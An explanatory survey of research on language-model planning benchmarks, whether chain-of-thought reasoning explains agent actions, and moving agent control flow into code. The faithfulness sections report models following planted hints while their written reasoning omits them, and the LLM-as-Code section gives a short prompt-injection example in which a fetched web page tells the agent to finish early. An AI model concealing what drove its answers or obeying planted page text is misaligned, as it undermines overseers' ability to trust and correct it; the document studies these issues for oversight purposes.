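GPT-5 solved 205 of the study's 360 tasks, one more than LAMA, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat every classical planner tested. A later paper, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), says Gemini 2.5 Pro also matched LAMA, but that model solved only 161 of the tasks. OpenAI's models improved quickly, from none of the tasks for GPT-3.5 to 20 for GPT-4.1 and 205 for GPT-5.

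The models' lead over the classical planners depends on two domains, Childsnack and Spanner. Plans in these domains repeat the same few actions, which suits language models. Without them, Scorpion Maidu would solve 181 tasks to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 156, and LAMA would solve 171 to GPT-5's 122.

Replacing every name with a random string reduced the number of tasks GPT-5 solved by a quarter, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer. Gemini's reasoning showed that it often identified a disguised domain from its structure, for example by working out that a puzzle about pushing things around a grid was Sokoban. It did this in four of the eight domains and never in the other four, but it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, so identifying the domain doesn't explain why its performance dropped so little.

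The comparison also leaves out how much computing power each method needs and whether its plans are guaranteed to be valid. A classical planner typically solves one of these tasks within seconds on an ordinary processor, while the models need large clusters of specialised chips. A correctly built planner never returns an invalid plan, but a language model can, so the study had to check every plan with VAL before counting it.

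### Valid plans and shortest plans

A valid plan can still waste actions. To measure this, Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld tasks for which they could calculate the length of the shortest plan. When each block needed for the goal starts in a different tower, and the one that will form the base is already on the table, the shortest length is

2 × (number of blocks in the way) + 2 × (number of blocks in the goal tower − 1).

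Each block in the way takes two actions to remove, and each goal block above the base takes two to place. In the smallest mixed task, the goal is to put one block on another. Seven blocks cover the first and three cover the second, so there are ten blocks to remove and one to place, and the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

They made the tasks steadily larger until the model failed. These are the counts from the paper's appendix:

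| What grows | Tasks | Valid plans, Gemini 3 Pro | Shortest possible, Gemini 3 Pro | Valid plans, LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height, number of towers and number of goal blocks | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| Number of goal blocks, one per tower | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Height of the towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Number of goal blocks, two per tower | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |

Of the model's 61 valid plans, 43 were as short as possible. The longest of these had 788 actions. (The main text gives a success rate of about 58% for both sets that add goal blocks, but the appendix shows 33% and 36%.)

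The model was least efficient when two goal blocks shared a tower. The shortest plan then moves some goal blocks straight from their old tower to the new one, but the model usually put them on the table first. This made most of its plans 25% to 35% longer than necessary. On two of the smaller tasks of this type, LAMA found the shortest plan and the model didn't.

LAMA had only 60 seconds per task here, compared with 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues, so it might solve the rest with more time. The tasks also have an unusually simple structure. A short program could produce the shortest plan by clearing each goal block in turn, and the model's reasoning summaries describe much the same procedure. For successful plans, the model used about 47 reasoning tokens per action regardless of plan length, as one would expect if it worked through the blocks one by one rather than searching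 among many possible plans.

Past a certain size, the model failed abruptly. On one task that needed 1,614 actions, it returned a plan with 16.

### Losing count in a corridor

In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) made Sokoban about as simple as it can be. The player stands at one end of a corridor, the goal is at the other end and one box is between them, so the only solution is to keep moving in the same direction. They drew the corridor in text characters, with lengths from 5 to 100, and tested three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b, none of which was at the frontier by 2026.

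Accuracy fell steeply once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues think the models mostly lost count of the squares, with small risks of error building up as they do in a long chain of thought. A model with a 2% chance of miscounting at each square would get the whole plan right about 60% of the time for 25 squares, but only 13% for 100. This doesn't explain why GPT-5-mini did unusually well at a length of 50. It may have memorised similar puzzles.

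A second experiment supports the counting explanation. GPT-5-mini only had to translate the drawing into PDDL, and a classical planner found the moves. This helped a little, but accuracy still fell in longer corridors. The PDDL had syntax errors in 7 of 320 runs. More often it was well formed but described the wrong corridor, so the planner's solution was for a different puzzle.

This may be why one model can fail at 25 moves while another writes valid plans with hundreds of actions. PDDL names every block and location, so a model can look up which ones are next to each other, whereas it has to count the characters in a row of identical ones.

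### Choosing the wrong tool

*DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested plans that connect software tools, such as one that forecasts rain and another that predicts flood depth. Several of the 26 tools sound alike but do different jobs. For each of 233 requests, the model had to name the right tools in the right order and connect their inputs and outputs. Chen and colleagues compared each plan with a reference answer that experts had checked.

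| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Average of 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 68.2% | 54.1% | 44.9% |
| Chain of thought | 72.5% | 62.2% | 51.4% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 73.4% | 62.2% | 46.9% |
| Reasoning via Planning (another search method) | 72.1% | 65.7% | 41.2% |
| ReAct | 70.0% | 64.4% | 54.3% |

ReAct has the best average, mostly because it helped the smallest models. This doesn't conflict with its poor online results in the October study, because here ReAct built the plan one step at a time without running the tools or receiving observations from an environment.

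Longer plans were again harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost always right when a request needed one tool, but only 53% to 61% of the time when it needed four. To find out where plans went wrong, Chen and colleagues recorded the first step that differed from the reference. With four of the five methods, that step used the wrong tool in 50% to 58% of failures. In another 29% to 35%, it used the right tool with the wrong inputs or outputs. In most of the rest, it was an extra step. Some of these differences may be harmless, because a plan that reaches the same result in another way counts as wrong.

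Reasoning sometimes interfered with the output format. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 57.9% with direct prompting to 36.1% with chain of thought, and the share of its failures that began with wrong inputs or outputs rose from 33% to 77%. The researchers confirmed that a formatting conflict had caused the drop by enforcing the format through the model's interface instead of the prompt.

### Legal moves that lead nowhere

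The planning half of *MindTopo* gives models pictures instead of text. It has five puzzles: rotating pipes until they connect, drawing a line that separates colours, rearranging blocks, trapping a cat and untangling ropes. In each, the model sees the current board, makes a move and sees the result.

GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, solved 49.8% of 1,500 games. It solved 81.9% of the easy games and 17.7% of the hard ones. Games with ropes were the most difficult, with 20.7% solved. In an earlier version of the test, people had scored 99.9% on the easy games. The next best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, solved 19.8% of all the games. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 4.2%, although it had beaten the classical planners when it could read each task as PDDL.

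Ge and colleagues sorted a sample of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failed games by their main cause. In 41% the model chose poor actions, in 24% it misread the picture, and in 21% it was wrong about the state of the board or how a move would change it. Breaking the rules was the main cause in only 0.6%, whereas impossible actions caused most failures in the October study. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a validator that only blocks impossible actions would have barely helped Gemini 3.1 Pro here.

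Some failures began before any planning, when models misunderstood the rules. In the block puzzle, a player can swap any block with the empty space. On easy boards, Gemini 3.1 Pro and InternVL3.5, a weaker open-weight model, made only legal moves but played as if they could move only blocks next to the empty space, as in a sliding puzzle.

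## Whether the written thoughts explain the actions

A ReAct thought comes just before an action and usually gives a reason for it, so reading the thoughts is the obvious way to find out why an agent plays a puzzle by the wrong rules. The question of whether a thought explains an action has three parts, each with its own test.

In the three-block problem with C already on the table, the agent writes that B has to go on C before A can go on B, and picks up B.

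| Question | Test | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reasoning valid? | Check every step against the rules and the facts | B is clear, and it does have to move before A |
| Does the action depend on it? | Edit, remove or replace the text and run the model again | Rewrite the thought in favour of A and see whether the agent picks up A |
| Does it mention what mattered? | Add a hint that changes the action, and look for it in the text | Add a user's remark that A should go first. If the agent now picks up A, check whether its thought mentions the remark |

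*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning valid when its steps are correct under the rules of the problem and consistent with each other and with the conclusion. It calls reasoning faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on. Reasoning can have either property without the other. For example, if an agent wrongly believes that B is clear, writes this down and tries to pick up B, its written thought is invalid but still explains the failed action.

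### Right answers with invalid steps

A program can't easily check ordinary prose, so Puduppully and colleagues measured validity on their artificial maths problems. Each step has to define one quantity from earlier ones, and a checker tests whether it uses the right quantities and gets the arithmetic right. They trained a small, 124-million-parameter model only on valid solutions to problems with up to 15 operations, then gave it longer ones.

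| Operations in the problem | Problems answered correctly | Correct answers with invalid steps |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, about half of the invalid solutions looked fine by themselves. The checker found the mistake only by comparing the solution with the problem, and it was usually a step that used the wrong quantity. The answer can still be correct if the wrong quantity happens to equal the right one. Some answers were probably also correct by chance, since all answers lie between 0 and 22 and a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

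Writing invalid text can still help a model solve problems. When the researchers scrambled the first 30% of sentences in the training solutions, the model learned to write scrambled openings, and none of its solutions passed the checker. It still solved 74.9% of problems with 15 operations, compared with 24.7% for a model trained to answer without any steps. The rest of each solution stayed readable, which may account for much of the benefit. The models were tiny and trained for a single task, so the percentages don't apply to current agents, but they do show that a correct result is weak evidence of sound reasoning, especially on problems harder than those in training.

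Agents can also state a rule correctly and then fail to apply it. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em poker. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to break even, the rule it was using and its decision. In one hand, it estimated a 42% chance of winning and needed 16.7% to break even. It restated the rule, which was to raise if its estimate was more than 5 points above the break-even chance, but then chose to call, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

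Misapplied rules accounted for 33.4% of the 653 errors that Wang could classify, bad estimates for 37.8%, and close calls for the rest. Nearly all the misapplied rules (99.5%) led to overly cautious decisions. When the prompt told the model to apply the rule mechanically, misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, a reasoning model, misapplied rules made up only 8% of the classifiable errors.

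The models nearly always carried out the decisions they stated. The action differed from the stated decision in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These figures come from prompts that asked for the decision on a separate, labelled line. When Wang instead used a program to infer the decision from phrases such as "should raise", the apparent mismatch rose to 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini, because a model's reasoning often mentions several possible moves and the program picked the wrong one. Formatting errors may similarly have inflated the rate of invalid actions after thoughts in ALFWorld.

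### Editing the reasoning

The standard tests of dependence come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They worked with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tests and changed its chains of thought in four ways:

- They cut the chain short and asked for an answer immediately.
- They put a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there.
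- They reworded the chain.
- They replaced it with dots.

In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. In the original chain, the model multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model got 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

How much the model depended on its written reasoning varied between tests. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, so the benefit didn't come from the exact phrasing. Replacing the reasoning with dots didn't help. On most of the tests, larger models depended on their written reasoning less, perhaps because they could solve more of the problems without it.

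Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied the effect of difficulty more closely. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted the steps after it and had the model continue. The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer. MMLU is a collection of exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

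| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma followed bad steps more often on the tests where its accuracy before any editing was lower (86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%). On easy problems, it could usually reach the answer whatever the text contained.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the edits on GSM8K changed numbers or operations, while those on the other two tests inserted false statements. Jia and Mu therefore tried the missing combinations on Gemma. False statements led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of the GSM8K cases, while changed numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on a hard arithmetic task. False statements on that same arithmetic task had an effect only 18.6% of the time, so the type of edit matters as well as the difficulty of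 the task.

The 44% figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high, because the automatic scoring marked some correct answers as wrong. Two people who checked a random sample put the rate at 24%. They put it at 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the order of the three benchmarks stayed the same.

A low rate doesn't always mean that a model ignores its reasoning. DeepSeek's model, which learned from the outputs of a reasoning model, seems to have corrected many of the planted mistakes, which it could do only by reading the text.

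### Changing the activations instead of the text

An edited reasoning step stands out if it contradicts the text around it. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) avoided this problem by leaving the text unchanged and altering the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token.

Their puzzles consist of made-up facts in the form "the *r* of X is Y". The model has to follow a chain of two to six facts and write down the name it reaches at each step. The test works as follows:

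1. The model solves the puzzle.
2. The researchers change one fact, so that one step leads to a different name, and run the model again.
3. They copy the activations for that name from the second run into the first, at the place where the model wrote the original name.
4. They check whether the final answer changes to the one that the new name implies.

Copying activations to the targeted place in Qwen3-4B changed the answer as predicted in 76.9% of cases, while copying them to a random place did so in only 11.3%. This suggests that most written steps affected the answer. Editing the text of the same steps changed the answer in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the steps, by about 20 percentage points on the easiest puzzles and 7 on the hardest.

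Some of that gap may come from the method. The answer certainly depends on the changed fact, but copying the activations for that fact had the predicted effect only 83% of the time, so the copying misses some real dependence.

Difficulty also had a different effect here. Qwen3-4B depended on its steps about equally in short and long puzzles. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended on them less as puzzles grew, and the rate fell from 68.4% for two lookups to 29.7% for six. A model may solve an easy school maths problem without its written steps, but even an easy puzzle made of invented names requires every lookup. The link between difficulty and dependence therefore seems to vary with the kind of task.

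### The bias from scoring only correct answers

Both of these studies tested only questions that the model had first answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, warn that this can distort the result. Let *C* be 1 if the original answer is right and 0 otherwise, and let *A* be 1 if the model responds correctly to an edit. The difference between the score on correct answers and the score on all answers is

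E[*A* | *C* = 1] − E[*A*] = Cov(*A*, *C*) / P(*C* = 1).

The covariance Cov(*A*, *C*) measures how much *A* and *C* vary together. Leaving out wrong answers doesn't distort the score if the two are uncorrelated, but it makes the score too high if the same problems tend to produce both successes.

They tested this on 1,000 arithmetic problems with GLM-5.3. It solved 51.5% of the originals and responded correctly to 50.7% of the edits. If the two were unrelated, both would happen in 0.515 × 0.507 = 26.1% of problems. Both happened in 29.9%. The covariance is therefore 3.8 points, and dividing it by 0.515 gives a bias of 7.4 points. Scoring only the problems whose originals the model solved would have raised the result from 50.7% to 58.1%.

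The bias was also positive for three other models, at 1.6 to 6.0 points, though two of these results could be due to chance. The model solved each edited problem from scratch in these tests, so the score reflects its skill at arithmetic as much as its use of written steps, but the formula applies to any faithfulness score. The percentages from the two editing studies describe reasoning that led to correct answers, and the rate for failed runs could be different. This matters for agents because people mostly read trajectories to find out why a run failed.

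### The file-lock experiment

A single question can't capture how an agent's situation changes while it works. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, designed a small task around such changes. A folder contains three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching a locked file, and finish with the report locked.

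The first observation shows which files are locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches the lock on a random file. The agent sees which file was switched, but not whether it is now locked. If `beta.log` starts unlocked, one switch locks it and a second unlocks it. The agent can always work out the current state, because every observation and command stays in its context.

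Mouseli and Moayedi tested two models that can run with or without reasoning, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They measured the share of the agent's attempts to move or delete a file that targeted a locked one. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning before each command cut the rate from 22.8% to between 1.4% and 2.3%, depending on how much of the agent's earlier text stayed in the context. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

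**Old reasoning.** Nearly all the benefit came from reasoning about the current command. For Qwen3-8B, this lowered the rate by 20.9 points even when the harness deleted the reasoning from every earlier turn. Keeping the earlier reasoning lowered it by only another 0.5 points, which could be chance. These episodes lasted at most eight turns. In episodes of sixteen turns with seven switches, keeping all the reasoning made a clearer difference:

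| Before each command | Earlier text in the context | Attempts on locked files |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Commands only | 28.5% |
| Reasoning | Commands only | 4.6% |
| Reasoning | Commands and short replies | 4.8% |
| Reasoning | Everything, including earlier reasoning | 1.7% |

MiniMax's agents also did better when they kept their earlier reasoning. Keeping it may matter even more in a harness that removes old observations, which this one never did.

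The agent's replies often included a note such as "beta.log is unlocked". Mouseli and Moayedi picked 75 points in Qwen3-8B's runs where such a note was correct, then announced a switch that locked the file, making the note out of date. When the agent acted without reasoning and without its notes, it moved the newly locked file in 10 of the 75 cases. With its notes in the context, it did so in 31. With the notes still there, reasoning before the command reduced this to 21.

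In all 21 of those cases, the job had already switched the same file at least once, and the agent concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. It seems to have confused the new announcement with an old one. Numbering the announcements cut the errors from 26 to 13 in a fresh comparison.

To find out which part of the reasoning helped, the researchers took 400 saved contexts for each model and put different text before the next command.

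| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 40.4% |
| Dots | 46.6% | 39.6% |
| Reasoning from another episode | 82.1% | 40.0% |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 31.7% | 15.6% |
| The model's own reasoning | 5.8% | 4.3% |

These rates are rough, since the agents tried to move or delete a file in only 25 to 128 of the 400 contexts. The result for the table of locks is the most surprising, because the agent had the correct facts immediately before its command and still often moved files that the table listed as locked. Useful reasoning therefore has to both recover the facts and connect them to the choice of command.

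The last test used pairs of histories that were identical except that one file was locked in the first and unlocked in the second. The model reasoned about each history separately, and the researchers then swapped the reasoning. With the reasoning it had written for the locked version, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With the reasoning from the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of them, although its context still showed that the file was locked. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104. When the reasoning stayed the same and only the history changed, the decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs.

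The models differed when the agent also had to take account of a switch. With the reasoning swapped, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, up from 4, but Qwen3.5-9B moved it in only 12 of 303, up from 7.

Changing only the sentences about the lock altered the decision in just one pair. The agent apparently followed the conclusion and plan in its written reasoning rather than the facts given to support them. A false statement in a thought may therefore not be the cause of the action.

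The task is small, and both models come from one developer. The comparison between reasoning and no reasoning also doesn't control for the amount of computation, though the results with dots suggest that extra tokens alone wouldn't have helped.

### The gap between beliefs and actions

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence in a different setting in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, moves through a small grid where it must collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it sees the whole grid, reasons and then moves in one of four directions.

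They took the prompt from one decision and added the beginning of the reasoning from another, in which the agent had chosen a different direction. They made 396 such pairs, cutting the transplanted reasoning after about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length, and forced the model to choose a direction at once. On average, the model gave the direction that matched the reasoning a probability of 0.60–0.67, and the one that matched the prompt only 0.13–0.17. In normal use the model could have kept reasoning and might have noticed the mismatch, so the test shows only how strongly the text influences an immediate choice.

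The researchers added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. This always changed the model's preferred direction when the probability of its eventual action was below 0.7, and did so 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases.

Forcing a choice at many points in the reasoning also showed when the decision settled. In a typical case, the preferred direction stopped changing about halfway through. In 753 decisions, the text also contained an explicit commitment to a direction. The preference had almost always settled before that commitment, typically 523 tokens earlier. The reasons the model wrote in between may have strengthened the choice but didn't change it.

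The "gap" in the title is a measure of how far an action falls short of the best one, given what the agent appears to believe. Let *q*(*s*) be the estimated probability that the agent believes it is in state *s*, and let *g* be the estimated value it places on a state. With γ(*s*, *a*) as the state that follows action *a*, the expected value of an action is

*V*(*a*) = Σ *q*(*s*) · *g*(γ(*s*, *a*)),

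and the gap is the highest *V* among the four directions minus the *V* of the one the agent took. The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. Meanwhile, the agent's location became harder to read from its activations. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning helped turn beliefs into actions rather than making the beliefs more precise.

That inference is tentative because the value estimates are poor. They predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, while guessing randomly among four directions would predict 25%.

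There is also more direct evidence that a model can state a fact correctly without acting on it. In three examples, the agent walked into a wall even though the model correctly answered a separate question about whether that wall blocked the way. Okcu and colleagues also examined 682 cases in which the model's preferred direction changed during reasoning. Its answers to six questions about the current state changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, in only 14 of them.

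### What the reasoning leaves out

A model's written reasoning can affect its action and still omit something else that affected it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested for this by adding cues to prompts to favour a particular answer. The models often followed the cue and gave a plausible explanation that didn't mention it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models in a similar way in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and found that the models often acknowledged a hint in less than 20% of the cases where they had used it.

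Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out a typical version of the test:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers add a hint in favour of a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. Another model judges whether the reasoning mentions the hint as an influence.

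With three small models, at least 80% of the switched answers came with reasoning that didn't acknowledge the hint.

How often models acknowledge using a hint varies widely with the model and the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight reasoning models had followed a misleading hint. In 11.8% of them, neither the reasoning nor the final answer mentioned the hint. In more than half, the answer didn't mention it, though the reasoning often did. Someone who reads only an agent's final message would therefore miss much more than someone who reads its thoughts.

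Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't list everything that influenced a calculation spread across a large network. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. In many of their settings this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, and in one setting 60%. The reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

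Their other main argument is weaker. When they sampled 16 chains of thought per question, one model mentioned the professor's hint at least once for nearly 90% of the questions. But a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each chain would produce about the same result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89, and a person reading a trajectory sees only one chain. Repeated sampling also hardly helped when the hint was hidden in the formatting instead of coming from a professor.

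Some planning may not appear in the text. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations represented possible rhymes before the model began a line of verse. When researchers suppressed one rhyme, the model wrote a different line. Nainani and colleagues found no such planning in Gemma-2-2B on the same task, so readers can't assume either that a model has a hidden plan or that it doesn't.

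### Reading a trajectory

Suppose a log from the file task contains the thought "beta.log started unlocked and the job switched it once, so it is locked; move alpha.log", followed by a command to move `alpha.log`. A reader can replay the events and confirm that the thought is right about `beta.log`. The reader can also reasonably suspect that a different conclusion would have led to a different command, because swapping the reasoning changed the commands that similar agents issued.

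The log can't establish that the written thought led the agent to run this particular command. The agent might have moved `alpha.log` even without writing the thought, perhaps because the file comes first in the list. Something the thought doesn't mention, such as a user's earlier remark about the file, might also have influenced the choice. If the agent had written its plan ten turns earlier, the reader would also have to check whether later events had made the plan out of date and whether the agent had taken them into account.

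An invalid thought can be more informative than a valid one about whether thoughts explain actions. When Qwen3-8B wrote that a locked file was unlocked and then moved it, the mistaken thought was a likely cause of the mistaken action. A valid thought before a successful action is harder to interpret, because the agent might have succeeded without it.

Testing whether the thought affected the command requires rerunning the agent from the same point. A tester can restore the context from just before the command, then sample the next command many times with the thought intact, with it removed and with its conclusion changed. Fifty runs of each version would measure a rate near 50% to within about 14 percentage points. The test requires access to the original reasoning, which some agents, including Codex, don't give their users.

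## Why a plan held in a prompt is hard to analyse, and what moving it into code changes

Agents that plan by prompt are harder to analyse than ordinary programs. A program's code fixes the order of its steps, so a reader can often prove what will happen in every run. A prompt doesn't fix that order, though rerunning an agent many times from the same point shows how often it takes a certain action. Researchers have proposed moving parts of the plan out of the prompt, including the control flow, the record of the current state and the rules the agent must follow.

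### One task as a prompt and as a loop

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, use the example of an agent that has to fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. As a ReAct prompt, the task could look like this:

```
Fetch each of the eight pages listed below, summarise every page,
and then write a report based on the summaries.
Actions: fetch[address], finish[report]
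```

A harness would run this prompt in the usual loop, with a limit of, say, 20 steps. As a program, the same task needs only a few lines:

```
summaries = []
for address in addresses:
    page = fetch(address)
    summaries.append(model("Summarise this page.", page))
report = model("Write a report from these summaries.", summaries)
```

If the list holds eight different addresses and every call returns a result, a reader can prove the following:

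| Property | ReAct prompt | Loop in code |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses no tool except `fetch` | Yes, because the harness offers no other | Yes |
| The run ends | Yes, because of the step limit | Yes, because the list ends |
| The agent fetches every page exactly once | No | Yes |
| The report comes after all eight summaries | No | Yes |
| The number of model calls | At most 20 | Exactly 9 |
| The summaries are accurate | No | No |
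| The report covers all eight pages | No | No |

Everything that can be proved about the ReAct agent follows from its harness, which is also code. Neither the ReAct agent nor the version with its plan in code guarantees the quality of the model's writing.

A web page can also do more damage in the ReAct version. If page 3 contains the sentence "You now have enough information, so write the report," the model could end the run early. In the loop, the same sentence could spoil a summary and perhaps the report, but the program would still fetch the other five pages.

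The loop's guarantees hold only if every call returns a result. If page 5 has moved, this program either stops with an error or summarises an error message, while a ReAct agent might try another address.

### A rule in a prompt is a request

A ReAct agent samples its next action from the model's probabilities, so an instruction such as "fetch each page" makes the right action likely but doesn't guarantee it. In Qi and colleagues' example, the model may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or finish too early. They accept that a capable model will follow a short set of instructions most of the time.

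*Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 50 biology tasks. With a ReAct harness, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't call its tools properly, and the agent stopped early, wrongly treating the task as finished. Many harnesses, including Codex's, treat a reply without a tool call as the final answer, which may explain the early stop. Grok3-beta, in the same kind of harness, earned the highest total score in the study.

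Longer lists of rules are harder to follow. Qi and colleagues describe instructions with more than twenty rules for adding a feature to a Python project. The rules include running the linter, a program that checks code for common mistakes, before every commit and changing no more than three files per commit. They write that models tend to forget rules about the order of work before other rules, but they give no figures from their own agents.

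When the plan is in code, the function that makes a commit can run the linter first and stop if the linter finds a problem. Every commit then has to pass the linter, whatever the model writes, as long as the agent has no other way to commit.

Removing the randomness wouldn't solve the problem. If the model always took the most probable token, the same context would give the same action, but nobody could tell from the prompt what the model would do in a new context. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) points out that ordinary software also has unpredictable parts, such as the scheduler that divides a processor's time between tasks. Ordinary software restricts what those parts can do, and the paper recommends the same approach for agents.

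### How small error rates add up

Small risks of error compound over an agent's run, as they do in a long chain of thought. Qi and colleagues argue that a stronger model can only slow this down. Suppose an agent takes each step correctly with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the run. The chance of success over *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ:

| Reliability per step | 9 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
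|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

The eight-page task takes nine actions, so even 99% reliability per action gives only a 91% chance of choosing all of them correctly. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets an agent run about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. Errors still compound at lower rates, but the effect may not matter much in practice. At 99.99% reliability per step, an agent would complete 99.5% of its 50-step runs.

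The calculation assumes that the agent never recovers from an error. If an agent with 99% reliability per step noticed and repaired 90% of its errors, its effective reliability would be 99.9% per step, and its success rate over 50 steps would rise from 61% to 95%. Whether recovery is possible depends on the action. Barke and Murali distinguish wrong turns, such as relying on out-of-date information, from actions that later steps can't undo, such as sending an email or submitting an order. The eight-page agent can still fetch a forgotten page until it submits the report.

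The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in every run. Suppose half the runs are easy and have no errors, while the other half are difficult and have a reliability of 98% per step. The average is still 99% per step, but because the errors are concentrated in the difficult runs, more runs finish without any, and the success rate over 50 steps rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98⁵⁰, or about 68%.

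One error can also cause others. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), applies a result about systems that learn by copying examples. A mistake can put such a system in a situation unlike its examples, where it makes more mistakes. With an error rate of ε per step, the number of mistakes over *T* steps can grow in proportion to *T*²ε instead of *T*ε. For 50 steps and an error rate of 1%, these expressions give 25 and 0.5. Dantas and colleagues suggest that this may happen after a safety check blocks an agent's action, but none of the studies they reviewed tested the idea. These further mistakes wouldn't change the chance of a run with no mistakes, but they would make recovery harder.

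Reliability per step also varies greatly between tasks. If a model got each action right 99% of the time, it would produce a valid plan as long as Gemini 3 Pro's 788-action Blocksworld plan less than once in 2,000 attempts.

Moving the loop into code removes only the errors in choosing actions. The program still calls the model nine times, to summarise eight pages and write a report. If each call has a 99% chance of a sound result, all nine will be sound 91% of the time. A ReAct agent also has to choose nine actions correctly, so with 99% reliability at each of the 18 steps, its chance of getting everything right is about 83%.

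### Putting the control flow in code

In what Qi and colleagues call LLM-as-Code, an ordinary program runs the loops and branches, and calls the model only for judgement or writing. The program can let the model choose the next stage, but only from the stages that the program contains. For a less predictable task, such as looking for security flaws, the model chooses each step, while the program sets the step limit and controls when the work stops.

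The program also controls what the model reads. While summarising page 5, the model needs only its instructions and that page. When a call ends, its full text leaves the context, and the part of the program that made the call keeps a short summary. The context therefore grows much more slowly than a ReAct context. It can still grow with the number of steps, because a loop over 1,000 pages would leave 1,000 summaries, so Qi and colleagues slightly overstate the benefit when they say the context grows with the depth of nested calls instead. A summary may also leave out a detail that a later step needs.

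They tested an agent of this kind on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on real computer desktops. Their agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they compared it with entries on the public leaderboard in June 2026:

| Agent | Step limit | Chrome | Several apps | Operating system | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 93.5% | 80.0% | 100% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 78.5% | 60.2% | 91.7% | 72.1% |
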